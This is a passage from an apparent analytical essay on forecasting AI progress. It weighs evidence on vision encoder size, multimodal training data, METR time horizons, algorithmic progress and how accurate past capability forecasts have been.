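Recent tests support the first half of that argument. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One example, from Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

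The 73 percent is a share of errors, though, and the best models made few. The top five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants. If perception caused the same share of their single-try errors, they misread only about 2 or 3 pictures per 100 questions. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the mix of errors partly reflects how they chose the questions. Google reports significant progress on the exam in the six months before its launch.

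*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) describes a harder test. Its 522 tasks use photographs and video clips, and one example is judging whether a car would fit through a gap between parked cars. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6 percent and people scored 93.1 percent, according to iXBT's *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report. The researchers sorted 8,573 failures by cause. Perception accounted for 53 percent, "latent inference" for 41 percent and abstract reasoning for 5 percent.

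iXBT adds the first two together and blames machine vision for 94 percent of the errors. That goes too far. The perception category covers properties that are visible in the picture, such as size or the direction someone is facing. Latent inference concerns what a viewer has to work out, such as a quantity hidden from view, and an encoder with sharper features might not help with that.

A more serious difficulty is that poor perception can have causes other than a small encoder. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, started with language models trained on between 0 and 800 billion tokens of text alone, then trained each on another 200 billion tokens, split equally between text and images. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the less of its attention went to the image tokens afterwards. A larger encoder would be of limited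 use to a language model that makes little use of its output.

The same study found that, with image data held at 50 billion tokens, adding as many as 200 billion tokens of text raised scores in every group of visual questions. Visual ability therefore depends on text data as well as on the part of the model that handles images.

Models also tend to fail in the same way. On tasks in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* that five or more models failed, typically 80 percent of those models failed for the same reason. Similar training could produce this pattern, but so could every model having too small an encoder. Differences between models are also hard to interpret. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reported scores on BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills on which adults score 94.1 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.7 percent, GPT-5.2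 34.4 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2 percent. Their developers do not publish encoder sizes, so outsiders cannot check whether size explains the ranking.

Models' visual abilities could still improve a lot, but the size of today's encoders is weak evidence about how to improve them. ViT-22B's gains on the harder recognition tests suggest that larger encoders would help somewhat. A direct test would be to train the same language model twice, once with a 0.4-billion-parameter encoder and once with a 20-billion-parameter encoder, including images from the start of training. No developer seems to have published such a test.

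### Do the objective and the data matter more than size?

Some of the largest differences in vision have come from the training objective and the choice of data rather than from parameter counts. To reach similar ImageNet accuracy, a model trained to predict pixels needs an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as one trained to compare views of an image. Training on a well-chosen 1.3 percent of a dataset raised an encoder's average score almost as much as making the encoder several times larger.

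*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* allows a comparison within one set of experiments. The baseline was a mixture-of-experts model with 13.5 billion total and 1.5 billion active parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens. Half of these were text, a quarter were for learning to describe images and a quarter for learning to generate them. The team then changed one thing at a time:

| Model | Language tests | Visual questions |
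|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.9% | 41.4% |
| 70% text, 25% describing, 5% generating | 54.3% | 43.1% |
| Dense model with 3.5 billion parameters | 52.0% | 40.5% |
| Images added only after 60% of training | 51.8% | 40.7% |

Changing the data mixture had a larger effect on both scores than switching to a dense model with about a quarter of the total parameters. However, the dense model applied more than twice as many parameters to each token, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The differences are also small. In a series of shorter runs, raising the share of text from 20 to 30 percent lowered the visual score from 36.1 to 35.0, but at 40 percent the score was 36.8. The dip has no obvious cause, so a one-point difference could easily be noise.

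More varied data can even improve a model more than additional data of exactly the right kind. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of visual questions and answers, and others on 20 billion tokens of these plus 80 billion of ordinary text, video or captioned images. All of the mixed versions answered visual questions better than the specialised one.

The training objective may matter just as much. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer et al., 2025) found that Google's video generator Veo 3 could do many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, such as outlining objects, detecting edges and solving mazes. Language models had gained such abilities in a similar way, by predicting text. An encoder trained on category labels needs a new classifier, or another model that uses its features, before it can attempt a new task. But Google doesn't publish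 Veo 3's size, and a much smaller generator might not have these abilities, so the result can't separate the effect of the objective from that of scale.

The evidence that size itself helps is strongest when everything else stays the same. Tong and colleagues increased the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model from 32 to 1,008 but let each token use only 16 of them. This raised the total number of parameters without changing the training data or the arithmetic per token. Loss on text fell with every increase. Loss on images also fell with every increase when the model predicted the features of SigLIP 2, but it levelled off when the model predicted the compressed images used by the generator FLUX.1.

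How much a model gains from extra parameters therefore depends on what it is learning to predict. A forecaster who knows only that a vision model has 20 billion parameters knows very little about what it can do. Parameters still matter, especially for language models, which keep benefiting from more of them.

### Can images and video take over when text runs short?

If developers run out of training text around 2028 to 2030, they will still have a great deal of unused video. Whether training on it can keep language models improving depends on which abilities are being forecast.

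Researchers measure the effect on text with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus video without captions or speech. The second model was trained on about a trillion tokens in total, and its perplexity on ordinary web text was slightly lower than the text-only model's. Training on captioned images made perplexity slightly worse, probably because captions read so differently from other text.

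This is good evidence that video does little harm, but poor evidence that it can replace text. Doubling the training data with video barely improved the model's predictions, whereas another 520 billion tokens of new text would normally have improved them much more.

The runs in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* address replacement directly. The team kept the total at 1 trillion tokens and varied the share of text, with image data making up the rest:

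| Share of text | Perplexity | Accuracy on language tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.27 | 41.9% |
| 30% | 16.73 | 45.0% |
| 50% | 15.98 | 46.6% |
| 70% | 15.68 | 47.0% |
| 90% | 15.48 | 48.1% |

These columns show that the models got steadily worse at predicting text as images replaced it, so image tokens did not substitute for text. The decline was small at first, since a model trained on 500 billion tokens of text did nearly as well as one trained on 900 billion.

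Another experiment suggests that images don't help with text because of their content. Researchers trained models on 50 billion tokens of text and 50 billion tokens of images of varying complexity, then compared them with a model trained on the text alone. Single-colour images lowered perplexity by 0.21, and random noise lowered it by 0.18. Video raised it by 0.05 and real photographs by 0.08. Single-colour images contain no knowledge about the world, so they must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how training proceeded. The researchers attribute the harm from photographs to two difficult tasks competing for the same parameters.

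The model's design affects this competition. With blank images and very simple text, a fully shared network had a perplexity 0.27 higher than a text-only one. When text and images had separate feed-forward networks but shared attention, perplexity was 0.21 lower than the text-only network's.

The two studies disagree on whether video helps or harms text, though both effects are tiny. Tong and colleagues used raw frames and ten times as many tokens, while the later study used clips that came with text. Either difference might explain the disagreement. The later study also found that learning to describe images slightly lowered scores on language tests, while learning to generate images made no consistent difference.

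The case for visual data is much stronger for abilities that involve the physical world. Tong and colleagues trained models to predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation and 50 billion tokens of plain video planned routes better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation alone. In separate runs with 200 billion tokens, 1 percent navigation data was enough for competitive results.

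A forecaster therefore has good reason to count video as an additional resource for progress in robotics, but little reason yet to count it for mathematics or writing. The largest of these models had 13.5 billion parameters. The Meta and Oxford team suggests that a model with more than a trillion might start to use image generation to help with physical reasoning, but nobody has tested this.

### Is language going to flatten as vision did?

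Language models have already levelled off in some of the same ways as vision transformers. The largest dense language models peaked in parameter count with PaLM in 2022, a few months before image encoders did with ViT-22B. Scaling laws for both kinds of model either have a floor or must eventually reach one. ViT-22B barely improved on ViT-e on ImageNet, and language models have also reached the top of many older tests.

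In vision, though, only two things flattened: the size of encoders and the score on one test that had little room left for improvement. ViT-22B still made clear gains on harder tests. Language models' abilities did not level off when their growth in size slowed.

The best-known evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that each model completes half the time. This is the model's time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

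| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every 4.7 months. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Even so, the doubling time only ranges from 5.6 months at 5 hours to 3.5 months at 66 hours. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new set of harder tasks.

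Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's time horizons are based on unrealistic tasks. A computer can score all of them, none involves working with or against other people, and few penalize mistakes. He also considers the group of people METR timed too small and unrepresentative. These are good reasons not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to do any 27-hour job, but weaker reasons to doubt that models have improved greatly, since GPT-4 was measured on artificial tasks too.

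Extrapolating this trend requires as much care as extrapolating the size of vision transformers. Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, so two more years would raise the horizon from 27 hours to 2,700, more than a person works in a year. The trend is better founded than the line from ViT-Huge to ViT-22B because it covers many models from competing developers. It also measures results, which developers can improve in other ways when one input becomes too expensive, though there is no guarantee that they will keep finding such ways.

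The history of vision transformers is therefore a poor guide to whether language models' parameter counts will level off. It does show that parameter counts can stop rising without any sign that researchers have reached the limit of what models can learn.

### Why do size and data predict less than they used to?

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a forecaster who assumed constant methods over three years would underestimate a new model as badly as if they had missed a 216-fold increase in compute. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic writes in a December 2026 article that such algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

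AI models may now be speeding up the search for better methods. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's internal research. METR found that scores on a general index of capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Training compute kept growing, but METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration.

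Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80 percent of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't check this figure properly, because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, a much larger gain than the one in overall progress so far.

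Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between pretraining and capability, as the very different scores of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 showed. The models' parameter counts and the sizes of their text corpora would not have predicted the difference.

A model can also do more arithmetic when it answers. At 2 operations per active parameter per token, Kimi K3 uses about 2 × 10¹³ operations to write a 100-token answer. If it reasons first and produces 4,000 tokens in total, it uses 40 times as many operations with the same parameters. Its capability on a difficult problem therefore depends on how long it can reason, so a single score per model no longer describes it well.

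Vision seems to have benefited less from this last change. iXBT reports that longer reasoning, averaging 4,000 tokens per answer, did not solve the models' problems on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* and sometimes lowered their accuracy. A model that has misjudged the width of a gap can reason correctly from there and still give the wrong answer. Size and training data may therefore remain better predictors of performance in perception than in mathematics or programming.

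### How good have forecasts been?

The line from ViT-Huge to ViT-22B led to a forecast that was far too high. Recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened:

| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
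|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80 percent success | most forecasters | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

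The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey on when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of a comparable result by December 2027 at 7 percent.

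He gives two reasons for his errors, and both apply to almost any forecast of this kind. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he treated every percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. On a typical curve, going from 2 to 4 percent is about as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, because both roughly double the odds of a correct answer. A model that has just reached 4 percent on a difficult test may therefore be much closer to solving it than it appears. Near the top of a scale, the share of remaining errors that a model removes is a better measure of progress than its gain in percentage points.

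Forecasters haven't always been too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of predictions for the end of 2025. The median prediction for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The median was also about right for RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the median was 60 percent. The post originally listed the result as 66.3 percent and called the prediction fairly close, but a later correction raised the result to 72.6 percent.

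Oddly, one group predicted FrontierMath so well for 2025, while Todd, writing in or after August 2025, expected only 32 percent for 2026. The starting point may explain part of the difference. The survey listed a score of 24 percent for OpenAI's o3, and 40 percent was a modest step from there. A forecaster who gave that result less weight would have started much further from 40 percent. If this explanation is right, an accurate forecast depended as much on judging the latest result correctly as on choosing the right trend.

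*AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered extreme, has been among the more accurate forecasts. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as the scenario described. Forecasts of wider economic effects have been more accurate than those of capability. Todd and most others expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.
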